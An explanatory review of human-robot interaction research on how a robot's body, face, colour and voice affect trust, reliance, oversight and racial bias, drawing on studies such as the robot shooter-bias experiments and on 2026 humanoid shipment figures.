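# How a robot's appearance affects trust, supervision and resistance to automation

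## What robot makers choose, and what trust and reliance mean

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a human body, with a head, a torso, two arms, and legs or a wheeled base. Like robot arms and delivery robots, it is a kind of embodied AI, which means AI that acts through a physical body. Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the field that studies how people perceive, use and work with robots. Some HRI researchers study whether a robot's shape, colour or voice changes how much people trust it, how closely they watch it, and how they react to the prospect of losing work to it.

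For decades, the robots that worked and the robots that looked human were different machines. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, traces the split to 1961, when Unimate, a single arm with no face or legs, began pulling hot castings from a press at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. Honda's ASIMO had legs and could bow and climb stairs, but it was never put to work before it was retired in 2022. Faceless machines still do most of the work that robots do. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) counts over five million industrial robots worldwide, while humanoid makers ship tens of thousands a year.

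### Where humanoids work in late 2026

Market researchers roughly agree on how many humanoids companies ship but disagree on how the robots are used. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, over 60% of them for entertainment, research or producing training data for robot software. About 19% went into service and guidance, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing. Sellers's *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) cites the research firm IDC, which counted close to 25,000 in the same months and put about 30% of them in real-world work, up from 16% in 2025. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports 19,100, with more than 70% in "industrial and commercial" use. Part of the disagreement about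 use probably comes from differences in classification, since a robot that a shopping centre rents for a show can count as commercial or as entertainment.

Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter, which took the year's total past 38,000. Most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public venues (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Many of the people who now meet a humanoid are therefore passers-by with no training in what it can do.

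The industrial jobs these robots do are narrow. Sellers reports that Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 storage bins at a GXO Logistics warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, and about 25,000 at facilities of the parts maker Schaeffler. Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm are also customers, and a trial costs an employer about $500,000. Agility began trading on the Nasdaq in November with, by its own account, more than $300 million in committed orders. Figure AI's Figure 02 robots spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts before Figure AI retired them. BMW is now testing another company's humanoid in Leipzig.

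Tesla has yet to ship its Optimus to customers. Its second-quarter update described construction for Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, where it had removed the lines for two car models. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports "early production" there by October. The line could make a million robots a year, though Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects reaching that rate to take a year or longer. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) is more cautious, putting mass production by American makers as a group no earlier than the end of 2028. Boston Dynamics, the Hyundai subsidiary that makes Atlas, had shelved a stock listing by late September, and robots have become an issue in a strike at Hyundai.

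Chinese companies build nearly all the humanoids now on sale. Unitree shipped over 7,000 in the first half of 2026, mainly its G1, which has a strong position in research and education. On 28 July the US communications regulator stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, with some exceptions. Foreign vendors may still ship models it had already approved, and IDC expects them to keep these competitive by updating their appearance, hardware and software.

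The Norwegian-American company 1X intends its NEO robot for private homes, at a price of $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year, and that human operators would steer it at first because it could not yet work fully on its own.

### The choices a maker faces

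Someone at each of these companies has to settle the following:

- Body shape: legs or wheels, height, bulk, and how closely the joints follow human ones. Digit has legs like a bird's. The Chinese firm Galbot puts two arms on a wheeled base for heavy loads.
- Face or no face: modelled features, a screen, or a blank surface. Optimus has a glossy black visor with a lit outline where a face would be.
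- Colour and surface: white, black, metallic or a skin-like tone, on a hard shell or on cloth.
- Voice: natural or audibly synthetic, high or low, or none. Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026), in *Botson*, describe a small research robot to which they gave a distinctly robotic voice.
- Name: a model number such as G1, or a name that an owner could call across a room.
- Gender cues: these come from the shape, voice, name and manner together, so a robot can seem male or female even if nobody at the company decided that it should. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, made the decision openly with a female-shaped robot.

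NEO and Digit show how much makers' design choices depend on the buyer. 1X dressed an earlier prototype in black and gray, then switched to beige knitwear to make the robot more approachable, according to Dezeen's *Scandi robot servant Neo Gamma is dressed head-to-toe in beige knitwear*. The version on sale has a knit suit and shoes and comes in tan, gray and dark brown. 1X says the robot should "complement living spaces rather than disrupt them". A soft polymer layer cushions contact, and rings of light at the ears show the battery level and where the robot's attention is. NEO is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall, and it moves slowly by design, as Merritt (2026) notes in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that 1X also wanted to avoid the "uncanny valley", the unease that almost-human figures can provoke.

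Agility instead promotes Digit with performance figures. Before its stock listing, it told investors how many totes the robot had moved and what share it had moved correctly. A warehouse manager is buying throughput, so legs that bend backwards don't matter if the bins arrive. Optimus falls between the two, with a human outline but no facial features. Its body is white with black panels and a black head, and critics disagree about what the colour scheme means.

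Makers who choose a human shape for their robots usually defend it on practical grounds. Homes have stairs, handles and worktops sized for people, so a robot with human-like limbs can use them as they are. Madeline Gannon, a designer who works on interactions between robots and humans, doubts that this is reason enough to use the shape in homes. In Dezeen's *Inside the company building America's first mail-order servant robot*, she argues that people want clean dishes but don't particularly want a robot to wash them.

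1X has said what it hopes a beige knit suit will do. Experiments are needed to test whether the suit does it, and experimenters first have to separate some ideas that people conflate in everyday language.

### Human-likeness and anthropomorphism

Human-likeness is how far a robot's body, face, voice or movement resembles a person's. It is a property of the design, so an engineer could describe it without referring to users. A robot can be humanlike in some respects but not others. Botson, for example, has a humanoid body and hand-coded gestures for moods such as "happy" and "sad", but its voice is plainly a machine's.

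Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to a machine. A family that names its disc-shaped vacuum cleaner and feels sorry for it when it gets stuck under the sofa is anthropomorphising a machine with almost no human-likeness. A technician who has spent a week replacing the motors in a humanoid may not anthropomorphise it at all.

Engineers often use "anthropomorphic" to describe a robot's design, as Abu-raddaha and colleagues do for Botson's body. "Anthropomorphic robots win more trust" can therefore mean either that people trust human-shaped robots more or that people who credit a robot with a mind trust it more. Experimenters can test the first claim by randomly assigning people to a more or a less human-shaped robot. It is much harder to assign people to believe that a robot has feelings, so evidence on the second claim is more often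 correlational.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that a robot will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. This wording follows John Lee and Katrina See's definition in their 2004 review of trust in automation. Abu-raddaha and colleagues use a similar definition, a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions under uncertainty. Both definitions require a person to have something at stake, so someone who watches a robot from behind glass may admire it but has no occasion to trust it.

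Reliance is what a person does, such as following a robot's advice or leaving a task to it. It does not always match how much the person trusts the robot. Suppose a woman owns a household robot that carries laundry down to the basement. She trusts it not to drop anything, but it takes ten minutes, so she carries the basket herself. A month later, the robot has tipped two baskets down the stairs, and she has broken her ankle. She expects a third spill but relies on the robot anyway, because she cannot manage the steps. A questionnaire about trust would have predicted her behaviour wrongly both times. The mismatch can be greater at work, where a manager may order an employee to use a robot whatever the employee thinks of it.

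Overtrust is trusting or relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants. Calibrated trust rises and falls with that reliability. Too little trust leaves a reliable robot idle or keeps a person checking work that needs no checking.

Calibrating trust is difficult even for an attentive person. Agility reports that Digit worked at Schaeffler with roughly 98% "operational accuracy" over about 25,000 totes. If that means two totes in a hundred went wrong, there were about 500 failures. But a worker who watches 50 lifts has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no failures, assuming that failures are independent. Even a careful worker could conclude from such a run that Digit needs no watching, and would then be overtrusting it. NEO's reliability is also hard to judge because the robot looks the same whether a human operator or its own software is moving the arms, and its reliability may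 be quite different in the two cases.

### How researchers study the question

The cheapest method is to show people pictures or videos online. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes a study in which Jiangen He, Wanqi Zhang and Jessica Barfield had more than 1,000 Americans choose robots for jobs in several workplace scenes. The six robots differed only in colour, so with such a large sample, a consistent pattern in the choices has to come from colour or from something the colours suggested. But pictures pose no risk to participants, so a study that uses them measures impressions and stated preferences, and can reveal little about trust in the strict sense or about reliance.

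In laboratory studies, people interact with the robot itself. In a pilot study by Abu-raddaha and colleagues, six people worked on a small crossword with help from the robot Botson and from a voice-only version of ChatGPT, with three starting with each. Both helpers ran on the same language model. On a five-point scale, participants rated the voice-only helper 4.33 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83, but on average they were exactly neutral about which they trusted more for correct answers. Six people are too few to establish anything, and Botson also sounded more mechanical and required users to press a button before they spoke. A larger experiment can remove these differences. Researchers can also program the robot to make a mistake and record who follows it, which is the most direct way to measure overtrust. The usual weaknesses of laboratory studies are that encounters are short and participants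 reasonably assume that a university will not let them get hurt.

Field researchers study people in places where they already deal with robots. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist at the University of Lyon 2, does this in Europe and Asia, and he cautioned in Scientific American that findings may not carry over "from images to embodied robots". Fieldwork can reveal the effects of habit, boredom and work pressure, which an hour in a laboratory leaves out. It is weaker at identifying causes, because researchers can seldom change how a company's robots look. If staff at one warehouse watch their machines more closely than staff at another, the reason may be the robots' looks, the task, the managers or the accident record. People may also hold attitudes that they never voice in front of an observer.

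### Five premises

The view that a robot's looks are more than decoration rests on five premises. One argument is that looks affect how much people trust a robot, which in turn affects how they supervise it. Another is that looks affect how threatened people feel, which in turn affects politics.

1. People read social categories and minds into robot bodies. On seeing a certain colour or outline, or hearing a certain voice, they assign the machine a race or a gender, or credit it with intentions and feelings.
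2. These readings change trust. People place more or less confidence in a robot that they take to be female, for example, or to have a mind, than they would in the same machinery under a different shell.
3. Trust changes reliance and supervision. People who trust a robot more follow its advice more readily and leave more to it. They also do less oversight, which means watching the robot, noticing its errors and stopping or correcting it.
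4. Looks change how threatening a robot at work feels. With the job held constant, a human-like machine seems a greater danger to people's livelihoods, or to what makes humans distinct, than an arm bolted to the floor.
5. That feeling changes political behaviour. Workers and voters who feel threatened strike, vote or demand limits on automation in ways that they otherwise would not.

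## Does a human-like body make people trust a robot more?

A human-like body usually makes people like a robot more, and in some settings they also say they would trust it more. There is much less evidence that a human-like body changes what people do. The effect also depends on the robot's job. People respond well to a human shape in a robot that looks after a patient, but they seem to see little value in it for a robot on a production line.

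### Why it might

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed the "computers are social actors" account, which holds that people respond to machines with the habits they use with one another, mostly without thinking about it. In one of their experiments, participants worked with a computer that had no face or limbs, only text on a screen, and then rated how well it had done. Those who rated it on the same computer did so more favorably than those who used a different computer or paper, as if they were sparing its feelings.

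If text is enough to make people polite, a head and two arms may add little. But Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, note that how people respond depends on which social cues are available. Even a car front that resembles a smile can be a social cue, so a body with many cues could have a stronger effect.

In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so when they don't understand a machine, they fall back on what they know about people. They do this more when they need to predict what the machine will do. For example, assuming that a robot wants to get past them can help people predict its movements, even if the robot has no desires. They also do it more when they are lonely, because a machine that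 seems to have a mind can feel like company.

On this theory, a human-like body should bring knowledge about people to mind more easily, and learning how the robot works should have the opposite effect. Most experiments recruit people who have rarely or never used a robot, so the results may overstate how much looks matter to someone who works beside the same machine every day.

Both theories explain why people treat machines as social beings, but people can treat a robot this way without trusting it, because they may think it has bad intentions. Psychologists who study trust between people emphasise judgements of competence (ability) and warmth (good intentions towards others). A human-like body would therefore probably increase trust only if it made the robot seem more capable or better intentioned.

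### Measuring looks and reactions

To compare robots, researchers need a measure of how human each one looks. Many use the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, or ABOT, which Elizabeth Phillips and colleagues introduced in 2018. It now holds pictures of 251 real robots, each with a score from 0 to 100 that summarises people's judgements of how human-like it looks. ABOT also scores four aspects of appearance separately:

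- surface look, such as skin, hair and clothing;
- body parts, such as arms, hands and legs;
- facial features;
- mechanical locomotion, such as wheels or treads.

The separate scores matter because a lifelike head on a wheeled base and a faceless machine with good hands could get similar total scores. The scores come from pictures, so they leave out voice and movement.

Researchers usually measure people's reactions to a robot with the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Its five scales cover anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Respondents rate the robot between pairs of opposite words, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly" for likeability, usually on five points. The anthropomorphism pairs include "machinelike" and "humanlike" as well as "unconscious" and "conscious", so the scale mixes how human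 a robot looks with whether it seems to have a mind. Godspeed has no scale for trust, so researchers who want to measure it have to add another questionnaire or a task.

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) used ABOT to pick three robots: Toyota's HSR, which has a single arm with a gripper and scores 9.85; NAO, a small humanoid that scores 45.92; and Nadine, an android that scores 96.95. Each of 180 people in Britain saw a picture of one robot and read about ten household actions it had performed. They then wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each action, rather than answering on rating scales.

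Most explanations assumed that the robot had some kind of mind. For example, participants wrote that it saw creases in the fabric or wanted to look after the user's health. The share was 64% for HSR, 72% for NAO and 74% for Nadine. Participants explained HSR's behaviour in terms of sensors and scanning more often than the other robots'. The correlation between human-likeness and mind-based explanations was weak (0.18), and Kopecka and Such ran many tests without correcting for their number, so the trend is tentative. The high share even for HSR, which is an arm on a base, is harder to dismiss. It was probably high because participants had read that the robot ran a household on its own. A robot's behaviour may therefore account for more anthropomorphism than its shape.

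Participants also chose three words to describe their robot. They chose human terms more often for Nadine, but they also chose "eerie" or a similar word more often (14 times, compared with three for each of the other robots). They called Nadine intelligent no more often than they did HSR.

### The average effect

The broadest summary of the evidence is *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, published in 2021 by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch. They screened 4,856 abstracts and pooled the results of 78 studies, with around 6,000 participants and 187 effect sizes. On average, human-like design features had a medium-sized positive effect on how people responded to robots.

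The average combines widely varying results. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, and fewer measured attitudes, feelings or behaviour. When Roesler and colleagues looked at narrower outcomes, they found no benefit for perceived safety, empathy or how well people performed a task with the robot. Human-like features helped consistently only when the robot's job was social, such as conversation or companionship. These features included speech, movement and personal stories as well as bodies. Based on these results, a company that bought humanoids for a warehouse could not count on any benefit.

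### Liking and the uncanny valley

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. On his graph, people warm to a machine as it becomes more human-like, until it is nearly but not quite human. Then their liking drops sharply and they find it eerie. Their liking climbs again only when they can't tell the machine from a person. Mori expected movement to make the drop deeper. He drew the curve from personal experience and conjecture, and researchers began to test it in earnest only decades later.

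Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Each study showed people real robots, in person, in pictures or on video, and measured both human-likeness and liking with the Godspeed scales. Liking rose from low to medium human-likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. Mara and colleagues found no drop after that, but almost none of the robots looked human enough to test for one. Average human-likeness ratings ran from 1.20 to 4.14 out of 5, with a median of 2.61 and hardly any above 3.5. A third of the ratings were for NAO, which looks more like a toy than a person. The data therefore neither support nor refute Mori's claim that people's liking drops when a robot looks almost human.

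Even the rise in liking is modest, as human-likeness accounted for about 5% of the variation between samples. People liked talking robots more than silent ones but didn't find them more human-like, and although moving robots seemed more human-like, people didn't like them more. The same people usually rated both human-likeness and liking, so general goodwill towards a robot could have raised both ratings. Samples were also typically small, with a median of 21 people, and made up mostly of students and university staff.

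A second meta-analysis, *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021), seems to contradict this one. It pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large uncanny valley effect of 1.01 standard deviations. But besides robots, it included computer-animated characters, blends of two images and faces with distorted proportions. Distorted faces produced the largest effect, at 1.46. Studies that compared distinct existing figures, such as robots, androids, animated characters and humans, found an average effect of 1.20, so the effect doesn't depend on altered images.

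The two results are compatible because experimenters can reliably produce eeriness with near-human figures, but most people in HRI studies have met robots that don't look human enough to cause it. Most humanoids now on sale don't either. Optimus has a blank visor, and NEO wears a knit suit that isn't designed to look like skin. The uncanny valley is probably less of a risk for their makers than for the maker of an android with hair and eyelashes.

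### Stated trust

People can like a robot without expecting to rely on its judgement, so studies of liking are a poor substitute for studies of trust. In the first of two studies by Christoforakos and colleagues, people's expectation of relying on a robot's judgement correlated only weakly with how warm and friendly they rated it (0.14), and more strongly with how competent they rated it (0.41).

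The clearest evidence that a human-like body raises stated trust comes from *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025). Participants said how far they would trust a domestic robot with objects such as clothes and valuables, information such as passwords and card numbers, and living beings such as pets and children. Two experiments used only humanoids, whose apparent gender varied but made no difference to trust. A third experiment added a robot without a human shape, and people trusted it less than the humanoids in all three categories.

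People seem to have judged the non-humanoid robot on more than what it could physically do. A robot without hands may be a bad choice for holding a baby, but people also trusted the non-humanoid less to guard information. The Debrief's *Would You Trust a Robot with Your Secrets?* quotes the researchers as saying that this task makes no physical demands. Holbrook and colleagues also found that lower trust with objects and information was associated with seeing the robot as less intelligent and less likeable, while lower trust with living beings was associated with seeing it as less likeable and less alive.

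The evidence for those routes is correlational, so they are less certain than the basic difference in trust. The comparison also rests on one non-humanoid robot, and a friendlier or more familiar design might have done better. The participants also had nothing at stake. Krishnamurthy's earlier dissertation, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes experiments in which people answered questions after watching an online video of a robot that introduced itself as a household caretaker and talked about its abilities.

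Christoforakos and colleagues got a different result when people watched the robot perform. In their first study, 155 people saw a one-minute video in which the robot Pepper played a shell game, guessing which of three shells hid an object. Pepper guessed right either three times out of four or once out of four. The more human-like version had a name, spoke and pointed, while the other had no name and showed its answers on its tablet.

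People were clearly more willing to rely on the robot's judgement after it guessed well (an average of 3.03 on a seven-point scale) than after it guessed badly (2.10). The name, voice and gestures had no significant effect on trust, and they didn't strengthen the effect of performance. A second study, with 157 people, varied warmth by having Pepper either help a player or mislead them and gloat. Helpfulness raised ratings of trustworthiness from 2.22 to 3.37 on a five-point scale, and the human-like cues again made no significant difference.

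Pepper had the same body throughout, so these null results don't show that bodies are irrelevant. The cues were also weak. In the first study they raised Pepper's human-likeness ratings from 1.94 to 2.56 out of 5, which left even the talking version below the midpoint. They made the robot seem slightly more competent, although its guesses were no more accurate. This fits Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people trust humanoids partly because they seem intelligent, but here the gain was too small to produce a measurable increase in trust.

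Participants who found Pepper more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.41 in the first study and 0.27 in the second). But when the experimenters made Pepper more human-like, trust did not rise significantly. Perhaps people who already liked the robot rated it higher on both.

Both sets of experiments would make sense if appearance matters most when people have nothing else to judge a robot by. Someone who has watched a robot miss three guesses out of four can judge it by its performance, but someone who has only heard it describe itself must rely on its appearance. This is a conjecture, because no experiment described here varied both the body and the track record. If it is right, a humanoid home robot's advantage would be greatest when people see it in the shop and would shrink as they used it.

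A machine may not need to seem human to seem warm or capable. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 1,191 effect sizes from studies that compared automated customer service with human staff. They tested whether perceived human-likeness produces impressions of warmth and competence or arises alongside them. The data favoured the second model, and the researchers advise managers that costly human-like features may be unnecessary. The studies covered chatbots as well as robots, and compared machines with people instead of one robot body with another, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of a robot's shape.

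### Behaviour

One common way to measure trust through behavior is the trust game, in which a player receives tokens and decides how many to give to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the tokens given, typically by three or four, and the partner decides how many to return. A player who gives a lot can gain from an honest partner but lose to a selfish one, so the amount given measures trust under risk.

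Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot*, had 32 people play this game with Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask. They tested whether a "babyface" makes a robot seem trustworthy, as it does with people. A babyface has large eyes, a round face, thin eyebrows and a small nose bridge. Each participant saw eight faces, which combined large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows.

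Round eyes raised both stated trust and the number of tokens people gave. The four round-eyed faces averaged about 4.3 on a seven-point trust scale, compared with about 3.7 for the four narrow-eyed ones. Large eyes did not increase trust, and some participants found them "alien in appearance". Thin eyebrows had no significant effect either. The results therefore only partly supported the babyface idea, and the face people trusted most had small, round eyes.

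This is rare evidence that a robot's looks alone can change behaviour, because the robot said nothing and participants never learned how many tokens it returned. The stakes were low, though, as the only prizes were two £25 vouchers. The experiment also provides little evidence about human-likeness, since all eight faces were variations on the same human face. It suggests that details of a face can matter even when its overall human-likeness stays much the same.

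Maya Mathur and David Reichling tested human-likeness more directly in 2016, with pictures of 80 real robot faces. They found an uncanny valley in how much people liked the faces, and evidence of one in an investment game where people decided how much money to entrust to the robots. This suggests a near-human face can make people like a robot less, and trust it less in practice, than a less human-like face would.

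People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Christoforakos and colleagues describe an experiment by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp in which people worked on a task with a computer agent. People reported more trust in a more human-like agent on the questionnaire, but the quality of its advice seemed to matter more for whether they acted on it. Trust games and tasks with computer agents are still very different from working with a robot in a kitchen or a factory. Stronger tests put people in situations where following the robot could do harm, as in Holbrook's experiments on robots that advise whether to kill.

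### The industrial arm and the care robot

In *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020) surveyed 228 people in Germany online to compare how a human-like body affects trust in factory and care robots. Each participant read about a robot in one of these settings and saw two versions of it, one human-like and one functional. They rated their trust in each version, then rated that version on 22 scales between opposites such as "reliable" and "unreliable".

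Neither the robot's shape nor the setting had a significant effect on stated trust by itself, but their combination had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation. People trusted the functional robot in production most. This effect is too small to show that factory workers distrust humanoids, but it runs against the idea that an employer gains trust by replacing an arm with a humanoid. In production, people also rated the functional robot as more predictable and more usable. Adding human features to an arm may have drawbacks too, since Onnasch and Hildebrandt found that they distracted people working with it.

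In care, people clearly preferred the human-like robot and saw the functional one as cold, ugly and unsociable. Usability ratings almost exactly reversed between the two settings. On a scale from 0 (most usable) to 5 (least usable), the human-like robot scored 1.64 in production and 0.97 in care, while the functional robot scored 1.00 in production and 1.64 in care. People seem to judge a robot's shape by whether it suits the job. Similarly, Roesler and colleagues found that human-like features help most consistently in social roles, and Holbrook and colleagues found that seeming alive and likeable was important when they asked about the care of living beings.

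In care, the preference for the human-like robot was mostly about warmth. The human-like robot scored 1.46 points higher than the functional one on "warmhearted" but only 0.14 points higher on "reliable". Few of the 228 respondents were experts in either setting, as 14 worked in production and 29 regularly cared for someone. They were also judging drawings. A patient who has to be lifted out of bed would have more reason to care about the robot's grip, and may come to trust or distrust the robot on that basis, whatever it looks like.

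## Do people see robots as having a race?

A robot's colour is far cheaper to change than its shape, and most makers have settled on white or metallic finishes. When Ackerman (2018), in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, looked into why home robots were white, several companies said that white goes with other furniture. The engineers may not have considered anything else, but customers could still associate the colour with race.

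Most people will name a race for a robot if a researcher asks them to. Whether they then apply racial stereotypes to the robot is much less certain, and almost nobody has tested whether its perceived race affects how they rely on it.

### Naming a race, preferring a colour, applying a stereotype

The claim that people see robots as black or white can mean any of the following:

- Assigning a race: a person who is asked what race a robot is picks one from a list and passes over "does not apply".
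- Preferring a colour: a person would rather have a silver robot than a brown one, perhaps because of the decor, the dirt or simple taste.
- Applying a racial stereotype: a person expects of the robot what a stereotype attributes to a group of people, for example that a dark robot is dangerous or good at sport, and acts accordingly.

Researchers call a robot racialised if its colour, features or voice lead people to assign it a race. People who assign it a race don't necessarily treat it differently. A respondent can tick "Asian" only because a questionnaire included a question about race, then never think about it again. Someone who wants a white robot in the kitchen may simply prefer white appliances. Racial prejudice could affect trust and supervision only if people also apply stereotypes about that race to the robot.

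Preferences and stereotypes are especially hard to tell apart, because both can lead to the same choice. Asking people directly doesn't help much, since few will admit to a racial motive and some may not know they have one. So researchers have used a reaction-time task from social psychology.

### The shooter-bias task

Joshua Correll and colleagues introduced the task in 2002 to find out whether a person's race affects split-second decisions to shoot. Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, ran a version with robots, in which each trial went like this:

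1. The participant, who has to "shoot" armed targets and hold fire on unarmed ones, looks at a fixation mark for half a second.
2. Between one and four empty backgrounds appear, for a random time of half a second to a second, so that the participant can't predict when the target will come.
3. A robot appears against the background for 850 milliseconds. It holds a gun or something harmless, such as a soda can, a candy bar or a remote control.
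4. The participant presses a key to shoot or to hold fire, and the computer records the choice and the reaction time.
5. The participant sees for two seconds whether the choice was right, and the next trial begins.

Shooter bias is a difference in how fast or accurately people decide whether to shoot, depending on the target's race. In the original experiments, which used pictures of men, participants were quicker to shoot armed black men than armed white men, and quicker to hold fire on unarmed white men than on unarmed black men. Black and white Americans showed the pattern to a similar degree. A later meta-analysis of 42 studies supported the general tendency.

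Shooter bias requires race to affect people's reactions differently depending on whether the figure holds a gun or a can. Statisticians call this an interaction between race and object, and the robot experiments show shooter bias only if they find one. Reacting faster to black figures overall would not count.

In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) added robots to the task. They used pictures of NAO, the small humanoid used in many of the studies of human-likeness, and digitally recoloured its shell with skin tones taken from photographs of people. Participants saw these robots mixed with the human figures from the original experiments. There were 163 participants, according to the World Economic Forum (2019), all in the United States and taking part online.

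People showed the same bias towards robots as towards humans. They were quicker to shoot an armed robot with a dark shell than one with a light shell, and quicker to hold fire on an unarmed light robot than on an unarmed dark one.

People were also willing to name the robots' race. The researchers worried that playing a police officer might have made participants think about race, so they asked a separate group only what race the robot was. Only 11.3% chose "does not apply" for the dark robot, and 7.5% for the light one, as quoted in The Next Web (2018). Christoph Bartneck, the lead researcher, conceded to Ackerman that asking the question suggests a robot could have a race, even when "does not apply" is an option. He therefore gave more weight to the reaction times.

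The researchers gave the "white" robot in these pictures the colour of a light-skinned person, so it differed from the white plastic NAO that laboratories buy. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a robot in human skin tones. It does not show whether they also see a glossy white shell as racially white, though much of the public discussion has treated the two questions as one.

### The objection that the experiment primed people

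Within months, Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018) objected to the study's design in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias*. Before the shooting task, participants had classified the robots by race and answered questions about their attitudes to black and white Americans. Psychologists call this priming, which means bringing an idea to mind so that it influences what a person does next. If people had just been thinking about racial stereotypes, their reactions might reveal little about how they would ordinarily see a robot. Bartneck told Ackerman that race never came up during the main part of the study, but the objection concerns the questions and classification that preceded it.

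Ogunyale and colleagues ran their own experiment without those questions. They recruited 198 people online and showed them videos of the Darwin-Mini, a humanoid robot about 27 centimetres tall. Half saw a black one and half a white one. The robot acted out happiness by swaying or clapping, and anger by pounding its fist or punching the air. Participants said which emotion they saw and rated its intensity from 1 to 5.

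If people applied the stereotype of black people as angry or threatening to robots, they should have seen more anger in the black robot. Participants recognised its anger slightly more often (64% against 59% for the white robot) and rated it slightly more intense (4.17 against 4.01), but the difference in intensity was not statistically significant. Happiness ratings were almost identical (3.90 and 3.89).

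The experiment by Ogunyale and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that people judge a robot by its function when nobody has reminded them of stereotypes, because it had no comparison group that answered the racial questions first. The robot's colour might have made no difference to that group either. The experiment also used ordinary black and white plastic with no skin tones, and it measured how people read gestures, whereas Bartneck and colleagues measured how people respond to a possible threat. A racial stereotype could affect one of these reactions and not the other.

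### What remained without the priming

Addison and colleagues answered the objection more directly by repeating the shooting task. In Experiment A, they removed the human figures and moved the questions about the robots' race to the end. They recruited 113 Americans and analysed the 106 who made the right decision at least 80% of the time. Each person completed 128 trials with a dark and a light NAO.

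The effect of a robot's colour on reaction time still depended on whether the robot was armed (p = 0.008, meaning a result this large would be rare if there were no real effect). People took longer to decide not to shoot an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed light one. But they shot armed robots of both colours equally fast, so only half of the usual pattern remained. Colour made no significant difference to accuracy.

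The surviving half was also small. In the first block of trials, people took an average of 638 milliseconds to hold fire on the dark robot and 633 on the light one. In the second block, they took 627 and 619. These gaps are about 1% of the reaction time. They can be useful evidence of a mental association, but they can't show whether a person would let the robot do a task such as carrying a tray of glasses.

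The experiment did not remove every reminder of race either, because participants gave their own race on a form before they played. Millions of Americans fill in such forms without thinking about stereotypes, so this was a far weaker prompt than the earlier questionnaire. The reply to Ogunyale and colleagues is therefore sound on its main point, that a difference in reaction time can appear without a long series of questions about black and white people.

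We can be less sure that race explains the difference. Both robots were in human skin tones, so the design can't separate a response to a "black" robot from a response to a dark object. People may take longer to make out a harmless item in a dark hand. Addison and colleagues suggested running the task with blue, green and red robots, and with true black and true white ones. If people hesitated just as long over a navy blue robot, a racial explanation would look much weaker.

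### Did a brown robot make the bias disappear?

In Experiment B, Addison and colleagues added a brown robot to the dark and light ones. They also used three models: NAO, the toy Robosapien, and InMoov, which they expected people to find the most human-like. Each of the 312 people in the analysis saw only one model, in all three colours.

This time the interaction between colour and object was not statistically significant (p = 0.073 for reaction time and 0.619 for accuracy). Addison and colleagues wrote that adding the new colour had removed the bias "entirely", and Scientific American reported that the bias had disappeared. If that is right, makers could reduce prejudice just by selling robots in more colours.

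The results don't support so strong a conclusion. The p-value of 0.073 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, which means only that the data can't rule out an effect of zero. To show that the brown robot reduced the bias, the researchers needed to randomly assign people to a two-colour or three-colour version and compare the results. Instead, they compared two separate experiments that also differed in other ways. The second was less than half as long. Each person completed only 10 trials for each combination of colour and object, compared with 32 in Experiment A, so individual averages were less precise.

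The bias also persisted for one of the robots, Robosapien. People who saw it took an average of 595 milliseconds to hold fire on the dark version, compared with 583 for the brown one and 586 for the light one. These differences were significant even after a correction for the number of comparisons. It is unclear why Robosapien, a toy, produced the effect when the other two robots didn't.

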